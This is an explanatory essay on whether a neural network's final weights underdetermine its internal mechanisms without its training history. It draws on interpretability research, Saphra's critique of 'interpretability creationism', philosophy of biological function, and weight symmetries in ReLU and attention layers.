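# Why final weights may underdetermine a network's mechanisms without its training history

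## Features, circuits and the case for studying training history

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers usually study a network after its training has finished. They can read every number in it and run it on any input, but they still often end up with two or more incompatible accounts of how it works. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several accounts equally well. Some researchers think that part of the missing evidence lies in the network's training history, the record of how it reached its final state. Whether they are right depends on which questions the finished network leaves open and whether its training history helps answer them.

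### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a mathematical function $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the full list of its many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. The weights determine the network's output for every possible input.

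Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its data. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. *How a model got its weights* (Trott, 2026) uses the example of a sentence about coffee with cream and sugar. A model that gave "sugar" a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 on that token, while a model that gave it one in a hundred has a loss of about 4.6.

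The usual method for lowering the loss is gradient descent. The weights start at random values, and each step updates them by the rule

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and its gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The update moves the weights a small step against the gradient, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of data, hence the name stochastic gradient descent. A training history consists of the initial weights, the data and their order, and the weights at intermediate steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step.

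Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value of a training run, so the obstacle to understanding is complexity rather than hidden information. However, Naomi Saphra, who studies language model training and is now at Boston University, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that even companies that allow some look inside their models rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that seeing more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. Much of the research therefore relies on a few public model families, such as Pythia, that come with checkpoints.

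### Features, circuits and ablation

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The activations change with the input, while the weights of a finished network stay fixed. A neuron is one entry in such a list. Many neurons respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations (a fixed mixture of many neurons).

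*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that a feature's activity must predict the presence of a concept and that the feature must causally affect the related behaviour. The survey also cautions that finding a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, as researchers have done, does not show that this direction is the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

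Most current language models are transformers, in which some components work on each position in the text separately, while attention heads carry information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each token available to it, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to a running total that later layers read. The best-studied kind is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. In the sequence A B C A B, it raises the predicted probability that C comes next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds, at each position, information about which token came just before. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, a part of the network's computation that is said to carry out a particular task.

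To find out whether part of a network matters, researchers ablate it. They set its output to zero, or replace it with something uninformative, and see what the network can no longer do. In a related experiment, activation patching, they move an activation from one run of the network into another. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, gives the example of storing an activation while the model reads about the Eiffel Tower, then inserting it when the model is asked about another landmark. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component that produced the activation plays a causal part in the recall. Neither experiment needs checkpoints from earlier in training, so anyone who holds that training history is indispensable has to say what these experiments leave undecided.

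### The argument in five premises

In the argument for looking at training history, a decomposition is a division of a network into features, circuits or other parts, offered as an account of how the network works.

1. Many different weight settings compute the same function.
2. Features overlap, in that a network represents several of them in the same neurons.
3. So several decompositions fit a finished network.
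4. During training, structures form at distinguishable times and in an order.
5. That order favours some of the decompositions over others.

If all five premises hold, a researcher can sometimes use when and in what order structures formed to infer which decomposition of the finished network is right. This report calls that a developmental inference. The premises come from different lines of work, and a reader can accept some and reject the rest.

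Premise 1 is widely accepted. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, regard this redundancy as a central problem for reverse engineering, because it means that weights and activations give an obscured view of what the network computes. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) concludes that properties of one particular weight setting may be arbitrary details with no bearing on behaviour. However, this does not directly imply that we need to study training history. Bushnaq and colleagues propose rewriting the network in a form that stays the same under such changes of weights, and they compute that form from the finished network and its data.

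The inference in premise 3 is weaker than the word "so" suggests. Barez and colleagues note that overlap in neurons is still a hypothesis for large language models. Even where features do overlap, there might be only one way to separate them, given enough data and some assumptions about what features are like. Direct search provides better support for premise 3. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a search of a very small network trained on exclusive-or, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The search found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any one circuit.

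Premise 4, that some structures form at identifiable points in training, is an empirical claim with good examples. Induction heads appear within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models where researchers first described this timing.

The argument depends most on premise 5, which also has the least support. Inferring how the finished network divides into parts from the order in which things changed during training requires a further principle. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) mentions a developmental view of how structure emerges, alongside the geometry of features, as a possible route to better decompositions, but only as a suggestion for future methods.

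Premise 5 also assumes that there is a single correct decomposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects this assumption and proposes judging decompositions by how well they serve understanding, prediction and intervention in a given research project. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also questions it, given how much freedom networks have in their weights. Without a single correct decomposition, training history could still matter, though for a smaller reason, because a decomposition that follows the order of learning might be more useful for predicting the effects of further training.

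### Saphra's "Interpretability Creationism"

The general case for studying training is older than this argument. Saphra made it in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient named after her term for methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it got there. She writes that for centuries Europeans thought a cuckoo honoured another bird by laying an egg in its nest, because the host could show Christian hospitality by feeding the guest. Darwin's work on brood parasites cast doubt on that reading, and the host now seems to have been tricked. Saphra argues that much interpretability research produces explanations like the hospitality story, in which a researcher finds a neat pattern in a finished model and assigns it a purpose.

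Such a pattern may have other explanations, which have parallels in evolution. It may be left over from an earlier stage of training, as the human tailbone is left over from an earlier stage of evolution. It may depend on something that had to develop first, as the complex eye depended on light sensing. Structures can also compete, as when animals with a keen sense of smell may lose sharpness of vision, and some may be only side effects, which is how Saphra regards junk DNA.

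These analogies support less than premise 5 needs. A naturalist who counted the host's surviving chicks could learn that the cuckoo does harm without knowing its ancestry. Likewise, a researcher can find out that part of a network is idle by removing it, and history then explains why it is there. Saphra anticipates this objection, arguing that interventions on a finished model may test only particular kinds of behaviour, miss how features interact, or push the network into states that don't occur in normal use, where it behaves erratically. She told Quanta Magazine that if switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may simply interact strongly with the rest of the model. If a structure is responsible for a function, one might expect the two to arise together in training, which a researcher can check. These are fair complaints about crude interventions, but they leave open whether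 more careful ones on the finished network would be enough.

The essay comes closest to inferring a mechanism from training history when it discusses syntax. In some language models, words that are near each other in a sentence's grammatical tree have similar representations. This may be because the model handles language hierarchically, or because the words of a phrase like "football match" often occur together and the model has picked that up. Saphra takes two findings from training as reasons for more confidence in the hierarchical explanation: models encode more local information early in training, and they learn long-distance dependencies more easily when these can build on short, familiar phrases.

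The finding about early models is weak evidence by itself. A model that only tracked which words go together would probably also learn local patterns first, and the models Trott discusses do match the statistics of single words first, then pairs, then longer strings. The finding about familiar phrases is stronger evidence because it concerns what makes a dependency easy to learn. But it supports a claim about how such models learn in general, and doesn't by itself show that a particular finished network represents a particular sentence as a tree.

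Saphra asks other researchers only to repeat whatever analysis they run on the final model at several checkpoints and see whether their account still makes sense. She concedes that causal claims need interventions. Biologists studying antibiotic resistance, for example, expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for resistance to arise naturally, and she allows that claims based on observing training may also need experimental confirmation. She also grants that some claims need no history, such as the claim that certain neurons respond to certain properties. Even to ancient humans, she says, the purpose of many organs was obvious: eyes see, hearts pump blood "and brains are refrigerators". The last example slightly qualifies her concession, because it shows that a function that seems obvious can be wrong.

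Trott describes a study that follows the recipe, in which he and a colleague asked how small Pythia models come to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In one layer of the smallest model, two of the four attention heads began attending from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning at about the time the model began to distinguish the senses. Trott notes that this timing does not show that the heads cause this ability, so the researchers ablated them at every checkpoint. Performance dropped more than when they ablated random heads, but it did not collapse. Ablation made no difference at the earliest checkpoints, before the model could distinguish the senses.

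The checkpoints made the causal account more coherent here, but they did not settle what the heads compute. A head that attends to the previous word and a head that links nouns to their modifiers would both attend to "marinated". The researchers varied the test sentences to tell these apart. Heads in the smaller models failed easily, which suggests they follow the simpler rule, while those in larger models were more robust.

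In the same year, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed a more mathematical version of Saphra's idea in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They wanted to understand a trained network by studying the sudden transitions in which its structure forms, much as embryologists study an organism through the key steps of its growth. They credited Saphra with much the same basic idea, and Hoogland said the main difference was their emphasis on such transitions as described by singular learning theory, a branch of statistics.

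### The broader claims of 2026

Barez and colleagues distinguish two reasons for studying training. One is to explain training itself, and the other is to answer questions about the model, such as which of several competing explanations is correct. The underdetermination argument concerns only the second reason. The two most prominent recent arguments for studying training are mostly about the first.

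Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, argue in the conference paper *Position* (2026) that a science of AI must study training dynamics. They criticize the habit of leaving a model's problems to be fixed after training, which they name after the film industry's "fix it in post", where problems on set are left for the editors to repair. They recall that when the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI quietly added words such as "female" to users' prompts and left the bias in the model. They want researchers to treat a model as a snapshot of a process, and they measure progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a model's properties before training ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces the desired properties. In their view, most mechanistic interpretability describes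 what a model computes but not why those computations developed.

That case could succeed even if every finished network had exactly one correct decomposition, since researchers would still want to know why training produced it and how to get a different result next time. An account of a training process also applies to any model the process yields, whereas the underdetermination argument is about what goes on inside a single set of weights. The two arguments are most similar where Biderman and colleagues discuss levels of description. They argue that if a mechanism persists while the particular neurons taking part in it change, a claim about one numbered neuron captures a detail of implementation, and a scientific theory should describe what stays constant. Researchers can discover what stays constant by studying checkpoints, or by comparing finished networks that started from different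 random weights, which requires several runs but no record of what happened during any of them.

They also answer four opposing views. Some engineers think AI needs no theory as long as systems keep improving. The authors grant the success but reply that nobody can foresee failures without a predictive theory, and that what works at one scale is a poor guide to the next. Others think networks are too complex, or training too random, for theory to be possible. The authors cite scaling laws, which forecast a model's loss from its size and computing budget, as a partial theory that already works. A third group would hand the research over to AI systems. The authors are wary of this if the results remain opaque, because people would then get better models without understanding how they fail. Finally, some safety researchers want quick repairs after training. The authors agree that such repairs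 are often necessary, but they blame the habit of patching for recurrent failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). They do not answer the opponent who matters most for underdetermination, an interpretability researcher who wants theory as much as they do but expects to get it from further experiments on the finished network.

Simon and colleagues make the more hopeful case. They see a mathematical theory of deep learning taking shape, which they call learning mechanics, and want it to be the physics to interpretability's biology. They also hope it can do for interpretability what evolution did for biology, and like Saphra they invoke the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. The theory would help explain how mechanisms form. It would also help test what interpretability researchers now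 assume, for example that features are directions, or that only a small fraction of inputs activates any one feature. If researchers could use a theory of learning to derive such assumptions, or to show where they fail, they would have some of the principle that premise 5 lacks. But that would be a general result about how networks learn, and it would not require the record of a particular training run. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

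Their survey also contains evidence against the importance of any one network's history. Networks with different starting weights, architectures and even kinds of data often develop similar internal representations, and the similarity tends to grow with size and performance. If many histories produce similar representations, the details of one history should matter less for describing them. The extent of this convergence is unsettled because, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, the apparent similarity depends heavily on how it is measured.

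## What finished weights fix and what they leave open

The case for studying training history draws on three claims that are easy to run together:

- A function does not fix the weights that compute it.
- The weights do not fix a decomposition of the network.
- The weights do not fix the training history that led to them.

The claim about functions is premise 1 of the argument, and the claim about decompositions is premise 3. The claim about history isn't listed as a premise, but the argument also depends on it, because if researchers could work out the whole history from the finished weights, they would learn nothing new from checkpoints. All three claims may well be true of large networks, but some very small networks show that none follows from another without an added premise.

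### Networks with one or two weights

A network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another computes $f(x; a, b) = abx$. If it is trained to double its input, any weights with $ab = 2$ will do, such as $(1, 2)$ or $(4, \tfrac{1}{2})$, so the function doesn't determine the weights. But the weights can still determine the decomposition. If a decomposition is a list of the multiplications the network carries out, in order, then the only decomposition for the weights $(1, 2)$ is to multiply by 1 and then by 2. Arguing from many possible weights to many possible decompositions requires another assumption, such as that researchers have only inputs and outputs to go on, which is false of real networks whose weights they can read.

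Fixing the weights doesn't necessarily fix the decomposition either. A network with a single weight, $f(x; w) = wx$, doubles its input only if $w = 2$, so the function determines the weight. One person might describe this network as adding the input to itself, $x + x$, and another as tripling the input and then subtracting the input, $3x - x$. If both descriptions count as decompositions, the weight doesn't determine the decomposition. Most people would object that $3x$ never occurs in the network (nor, strictly, do two copies of $x$). The objection seems right, but it relies on a rule about what counts as a part, and the number of decompositions that fit a network will depend on that rule.

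To see what weights reveal about history, go back to the network with two weights and train it on one example, input 1 with target 2, using the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 2)^2$. If the steps are very small, gradient descent follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -(ab - 2)\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -(ab - 2)\,a$$

and the quantity $a^2 - b^2$ never changes. A run that starts at $(0, \sqrt{3})$ and a run that starts at $(2, \sqrt{7})$ both have $a^2 - b^2 = -3$, and both approach $(1, 2)$. In one run the weights grow and in the other they shrink, and nobody could tell from $(1, 2)$ alone which had happened. The weights do carry some information about the past, since no run could have reached $(1, 2)$ from $(1, 1)$, where $a^2 - b^2$ is 0. Someone who caught the weights before they settled, and knew how long training had lasted, could even solve the equations backwards and recover the start. So the claim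 about history also needs a premise, namely that the researcher doesn't know enough about the training procedure to run it in reverse. For real networks that is nearly always true.

Neither run gives any reason to doubt that the finished network multiplies by 1 and then by 2. Anyone who thinks the two runs produced different mechanisms must already believe that a mechanism depends on its past. Even complete knowledge of the past doesn't always settle a dispute about decomposition. In the network with one weight and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - 2)^2$, the weight after time $t$ is $w(t) = 2 + (w(0) - 2)e^{-t}$. A researcher who knows $t$ and the current weight can compute the entire history, but that history doesn't help determine whether the network adds $x$ to $x$ or subtracts $x$ from $3x$.

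### The independence objection

The most serious objection to the argument is that history drops out once the weights are given. Write $r$ for the result of any experiment on a finished network, $x$ for the input and $I$ for the intervention, such as an ablation or a patch. The weights, the input and the intervention determine $r$, or at least its probability if the network picks its words with some randomness. Adding the training history $H$ changes nothing:

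$$P(r \mid w, x, I, H) = P(r \mid w, x, I)$$

Once the weights are fixed, training history cannot change what the network does. A researcher can test two decompositions of the network against each other by running an experiment for which they predict different results. If no such experiment is possible, it is fair to ask whether the decompositions differ in substance.

There is a minor exception. Further training may depend on more than the weights, because many optimizers (the procedures that update the weights) store information about earlier steps. The simplest of these, gradient descent with momentum, keeps a running total $v$ of past gradients:

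$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + \nabla L(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, v_{t+1}$$

Two networks with the same $w$ and different $v$ will take different next steps, even on the same data. But $v$ has no effect on the network's output, and a researcher can save it with the weights or reset it to zero.

With that allowance, researchers can answer even some questions about training by experimenting on finished networks. In The Gradient, Saphra recalls that she and her coauthors trained text classifiers many times with different random seeds and found that the models fell into distinct clusters, which generalized differently. They suspected that some training runs had become trapped in separate regions of the loss surface, but the models in the worse cluster might just have been slower and would have reached the better one in time. Checkpoints helped to rule this out, because models near the centre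 of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster. Training the finished models for longer could have tested much the same thing.

The objection is limited, however, because the equation describes what follows from the weights, and a researcher who has the weights may know very little of what follows from them. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, but finding them takes a search that someone who saw 89 multiplied by 97 can skip. A training record could help in the same way even if the finished network contains the whole answer. The argument for history would then be that it saves work, possibly a great deal of it.

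### Identical weights and different histories

Two large networks could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, have exactly the same weights but different training histories. Whether they share a mechanism depends on what "mechanism" means, and researchers use the related word "mechanistic" loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses of the word. Two refer to research, either from one particular community or on interpretability in general, and the other two concern networks.

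In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research is the search for causal mechanisms. These are functions that turn some of a model's variables into others in a lawlike way, through the model's intermediate representations. Two networks with identical weights have all the same such functions, so they share their mechanisms. Saphra, who coined "interpretability creationism", helped write this definition, which does not refer to training.

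In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals counts as mechanistic, including a finding that some neuron is active on French text. Many such descriptions can be true at once, so having several doesn't show underdetermination. Even causal accounts may only seem to conflict. Some researchers want a mechanistic explanation to trace the complete path from input to output, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the induction head explanation falls short of this. A full account would also have to explain how the model recognizes "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, and how attending to an earlier "B" leads it to predict another. Two partial accounts may cover different parts of the same path. They may also differ only in detail, since a simpler causal model can faithfully summarize a more complicated one. Premise 3 therefore needs accounts that cover the same behaviour at the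 same level of detail and still contradict each other.

### What a part is for

Researchers also say what a network's parts are for, as when they call an attention head a copying head. Philosophers of biology have long argued about what makes such statements true, and on one of their two main accounts, a part's function depends on its history.

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) defines a part's function relative to an explanation of something the whole system can do. A part has the function of doing $\phi$ if it can do $\phi$ in that system and the explanation adequately accounts for the system's capacity partly by citing this ability. The heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how blood carries food and oxygen around the body. Philosophers call this a causal-role function, and it does not depend on why the part is there. Cummins imagines that a stone fell from an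 ancient building onto a mosaic and stuck there, and that local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. The stone has the function of casting a shadow that shows the time, although nobody put it there to do so.

On the rival, selected-effect view, a part's function is the effect that explains why the part was kept. Neander (1991) defends this view for biology, where a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, gives a broader version that covers anything copied from earlier examples whose effects helped the line survive. Selected-effect functions make sense of malfunction, because a deaf ear still has the function of hearing. Causal-role functions seem unable to do this, since a part's causal role can't be something the part is unable to do, but *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* argues that this usual contrast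 is a mistake. The two views can also coexist. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that functional analysis mainly explains present capacities, but argues that he goes too far in making history entirely irrelevant to function.

Training may not select anything in the required sense, because gradient descent adjusts one set of weights and no population of rival parts reproduces. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports that many philosophers also derive functions from learning, and that Justin Garson counts a process as selection if some things persist while others don't, even without reproduction. Training with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, comes fairly close to this, because a connection usually stays large only if it keeps helping to lower the loss. Without weight decay, a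 useless connection may stay as it was, so a connection's survival isn't evidence of what it is for.

If training does select, the two networks with identical weights could differ in the functions of their parts. The philosopher Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, which Language Log's *Retraction Watch* quotes, is the best-known case of this kind. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by pure coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write his articles, and nobody notices. Davidson held that the replica recognizes no one and means nothing by its words, because it has never learned anything. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, extends the verdict to his body. Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to some observer's interests, because they have no evolutionary past. (An ordinary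 copy of a weights file is not a Swampman, since on Millikan's theory functions can pass down through copying.)

Many philosophers find this hard to believe, and the dispute may also seem to be about words. Millikan responds by asking what we can learn about one thing from another. Humans resemble one another because they come from a common stock, so scientists can study some humans and draw conclusions about the rest. Swampman doesn't come from that stock, so there is no causal reason to expect what is true of humans in general to be true of him. But we can infer almost anything about Davidson from Swampman, because they are physically the same. For networks, this argument makes training history relevant to generalizing from one network to others produced by the same process, but it gives no reason to decompose two networks with identical weights differently.

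The choice between theories of function can make little difference for a vestigial part. Suppose a neuron lowered the loss early in training, other neurons later took over its role, and ablating it now makes no difference on any input. On Cummins's account, it has no function in producing the network's behaviour. Several versions of selected-effect theory also imply that it has no function now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "modern history" versions that consider only recent selection, so that an emu's wings no longer have the function of flight. Millikan likewise thinks it would be confusing to say that a vestigial trait has a proper function it can no longer serve. But the neuron is vestigial only because of its history. If a network got the same weights by sheer chance, the corresponding neuron would be just as idle but not vestigial, because it would not be left over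 from an earlier role.

The theories disagree more clearly about a part that training kept for one reason but that now also does something else. If training kept an attention head because it copied names, and the head also helps with a task absent from the training data, it has a causal role in that task but no selected function there. No ablation could settle this disagreement, because both theories predict the same result.

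History might also matter to what a network's features represent, because on some theories what a state represents depends on the function it was selected for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a difficult case, in which a frog snaps at small, dark, moving things in surroundings where all such things are flies and all flies are such things. Jerry Fodor argued that selection then cannot settle whether the frog detects flies or small, dark, moving things, since snapping at one was always snapping at the other. Neander replied that the frog's visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and motion and not to being a fly, so selection can only have favoured detecting those properties. This is a good reply, but a researcher could establish the sensitivity by testing a living frog. Likewise, when two properties always occurred together in the training data, we cannot tell from the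 training record which one a feature represents, but we may be able to find out by testing the network on new inputs that have only one of them.

### History as evidence or as part of the answer

Training history may be evidence for something that is true of the finished network anyway, or it may be part of what makes a decomposition true. A perfect duplicate of a banknote is still a forgery because being genuine depends on who printed it, whereas having a tear depends only on the note itself, even though a photograph from last week may show when the tear appeared. If a claim could be true of one of the two identical networks and false of the other, history is part of what makes it true; otherwise, history can at most be evidence for it.

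If two networks have the same final weights, "Removing this head stops the network copying names" is true of both or of neither, but "Training kept this head because it copied names" may be true of only one. Including the second sort of claim in the definition of a mechanism makes premise 5 much easier to defend, but the weights then leave the mechanism open for the uninteresting reason that the definition mentions something outside them. Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that selected functions can help to explain how bodies and brains operate even though those functions have no relevant causal power of their own. This partly answers the independence objection, but the argument is stronger in physiology, where scientists want to describe a normal heart and meet many abnormal ones, than for a single network they can examine weight by weight.

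A developmental inference, as the argument uses it, treats history as evidence. Bayes' rule states what such evidence has to do. Let $R$ be everything a researcher has found out about the finished network so far, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two rival decompositions. Then

$$\frac{P(D_1 \mid R, H)}{P(D_2 \mid R, H)} = \frac{P(D_1 \mid R)}{P(D_2 \mid R)} \times \frac{P(H \mid R, D_1)}{P(H \mid R, D_2)}$$

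History contributes only through the last fraction, which differs from 1 only if the observed course of training was more likely on one decomposition than on the other. Estimating the fraction takes some general knowledge of how networks learn, which is the principle missing from premise 5. If the weights do fix which decomposition is right, the fraction could not change the answer for a researcher who had worked out everything that follows from the weights, but it might matter a lot for everyone else.

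### What kind of underdetermination this is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two problems that both apply to networks. One of them, holist underdetermination, arises because scientists never test a hypothesis alone, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of their assumptions was wrong. If an ablation has an unexpected effect, the decomposition may be wrong, or researchers may have wrongly assumed that replacing the missing activation with zero was harmless. Saphra's complaint that interventions push networks into abnormal states is an example of this problem.

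The problem behind premise 3 is contrastive underdetermination, in which the same evidence supports rival theories. The entry's simplest example is a shopper who spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each. The total rules out six oranges but leaves several combinations possible. Looking in the shopping bag would show which combination the shopper bought, so this underdetermination is only transient. Underdetermination is permanent if no possible evidence could decide between the rival theories.

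Much of the underdetermination that interpretability researchers face may be transient, meaning that further evidence could resolve it. Two accounts of a network can fit every ablation tried so far and still predict different results for an untried one. With only 100 components, there are $2^{100}$ ways of choosing which to remove, or about $10^{30}$, so researchers will never try them all. A well-chosen experiment may still distinguish two rival accounts, but someone has to think of both first. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of later theories that their own evidence already supported. An interpretability researcher with a single neat account may likewise be overlooking a rival that fits the same evidence. Others, such as Philip Kitcher, reply that a merely possible rival is no reason to give up a good theory until someone produces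 it. Direct search has produced such rivals for some small networks.

Permanent underdetermination is harder to find in a network than in physics. Newton's theory makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so we cannot observe which is true. In a network we can inspect every weight and activation, so rival decompositions cannot differ over a hidden variable. If they predict the same result for every experiment, they can differ only in how they group or describe what we can observe. In the Newtonian case, we can drop the claim about absolute velocity and keep the rest of the theory, and much the same response works for the dispute between $x + x$ and $3x - x$. Stanford points out in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2023) that declining to say more than the evidence supports does not amount to offering a rival theory.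 Likewise, someone who reports only what every experiment would show has not proposed another decomposition.

Sometimes the question is also incomplete. Millikan observes that a washing machine, considered only as a lump of matter, has no single causal-role analysis. The analysis depends on whether we want to explain how the machine cleans clothes or how it rattles the dishes in the cupboard, and on which inputs and conditions we allow. For example, pouring in hot water from a bucket was normal for machines of the 1920s but isn't now. A request for "the mechanism" of a language model is similarly vague until someone specifies the behaviour, the range of inputs and the level of detail. Two researchers who specify these differently may both be right. The training data might suggest a natural range of inputs, but a researcher who has the data doesn't need checkpoints to find it.

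The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that evidence can support one theory more than another even when both have the same observable consequences, for example when only one follows from a more general theory that has independent support. Training history could support one decomposition of a network over another in this way, if a well-tested theory of learning implied that networks with that history build one kind of structure and not another. The rival decompositions would still have to disagree about more than how to describe the same causal facts, and researchers would have to test the theory on networks whose decomposition they already knew by other means.

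## Different weights that compute the same function

Even a network with one or two weights can compute the same function with different weight values. Networks of ordinary size have far more of these equivalent settings, many of which come from a few operations that researchers can write down exactly.

### Exact symmetries

Take a layer of neurons that apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, outgoing weights $a_j$ and a constant $b_j$ called a bias, the layer passes on the sum

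$$\sum_j a_j \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so we can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the function, as long as each neuron keeps its own weights. Four different neurons have $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ orders, which gives 24 weight settings for one function. A layer of 512 different neurons has more than $10^{1166}$ such settings.

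We can also rescale a neuron. A ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 3, an outgoing weight of 2 and no bias turns a positive input $x$ into $6x$ and a negative one into 0. An incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 6 give the same results. We can multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number if we divide its outgoing weights by the same number, so each neuron has a continuous range of equivalent settings. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for smooth S-shaped activation functions such as tanh, though reordering still works. Instead of rescaling a tanh neuron, we can only flip the signs of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$.

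As in the network $abx$, where a run starts partly determines which of the equivalent settings it ends at. This trace of the run's history doesn't affect what the neuron computes.

If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the network's function, because the neuron's output doesn't reach the rest of the network. This freedom comes from the particular weight values rather than the architecture, and it disappears if an outgoing weight changes to 0.1. Mathematicians have proved for some families of networks that reordering and rescaling neurons are the only weight changes that preserve the function exactly, but such proofs have to exclude exceptional cases like neurons with no nonzero outgoing weights.

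Attention heads have much more freedom. A head scores a pair of positions by multiplying the activations at one of them by a query matrix $W_Q$ and those at the other by a key matrix $W_K$, and then combining the results:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j$$

The query and key matrices affect the attention score only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes how, for any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_K$ with $M W_K$ and $W_Q$ with $(M^{-1})^\top W_Q$ leaves this product unchanged. In a head of size 64, $M$ has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ entries, and almost every choice of them makes $M$ invertible, so the query and key matrices have 4,096 free dimensions. The two matrices that carry information from the attended position to the head's output have another 4,096.

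These numbers are large but a small share of the total. Morrow (2026) calculates in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that half of a layer's query and key weights are redundant in this sense if the layer has one full-sized head, and only $1/(2H)$ if it divides the same width among $H$ heads. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has 12 heads in each layer, so the share is about 4%. Many newer models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. $M$ must then commute with these rotations, which by Morrow's count reduces the freedom in a head of size 64 from 4,096 dimensions to 64.

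The symmetries rule out some decompositions. For example, the fifth coordinate of a plain head's query vector has no fixed meaning, because a change of $M$ would scramble it without affecting the network's output. We can still interpret what the whole head attends to, since changing $M$ doesn't affect it. We can also interpret individual ReLU neurons, since reordering only changes their names and rescaling only changes their units.

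### Degeneracy and the learning coefficient

Exact symmetries are one source of degeneracy, which is the existence of directions in which the weights can change with no effect, or almost none, on the loss. Singular learning theory measures degeneracy by volume. Let $K(w)$ be the loss at $w$ minus the lowest loss the model can reach, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of all weight settings with $K(w) < \varepsilon$. According to Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, a review by the theory's founder, the volume for small $\varepsilon$ is proportional to

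$$\varepsilon^{\lambda} \, (-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $m$ is its multiplicity. When $\lambda$ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as we require a lower loss, so many settings near the best one are almost as good.

In a regular model, the loss has one lowest point and rises quadratically in every direction. The simplest example with two parameters is $K = a^2 + b^2$. The settings with $K < \varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$. A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$.

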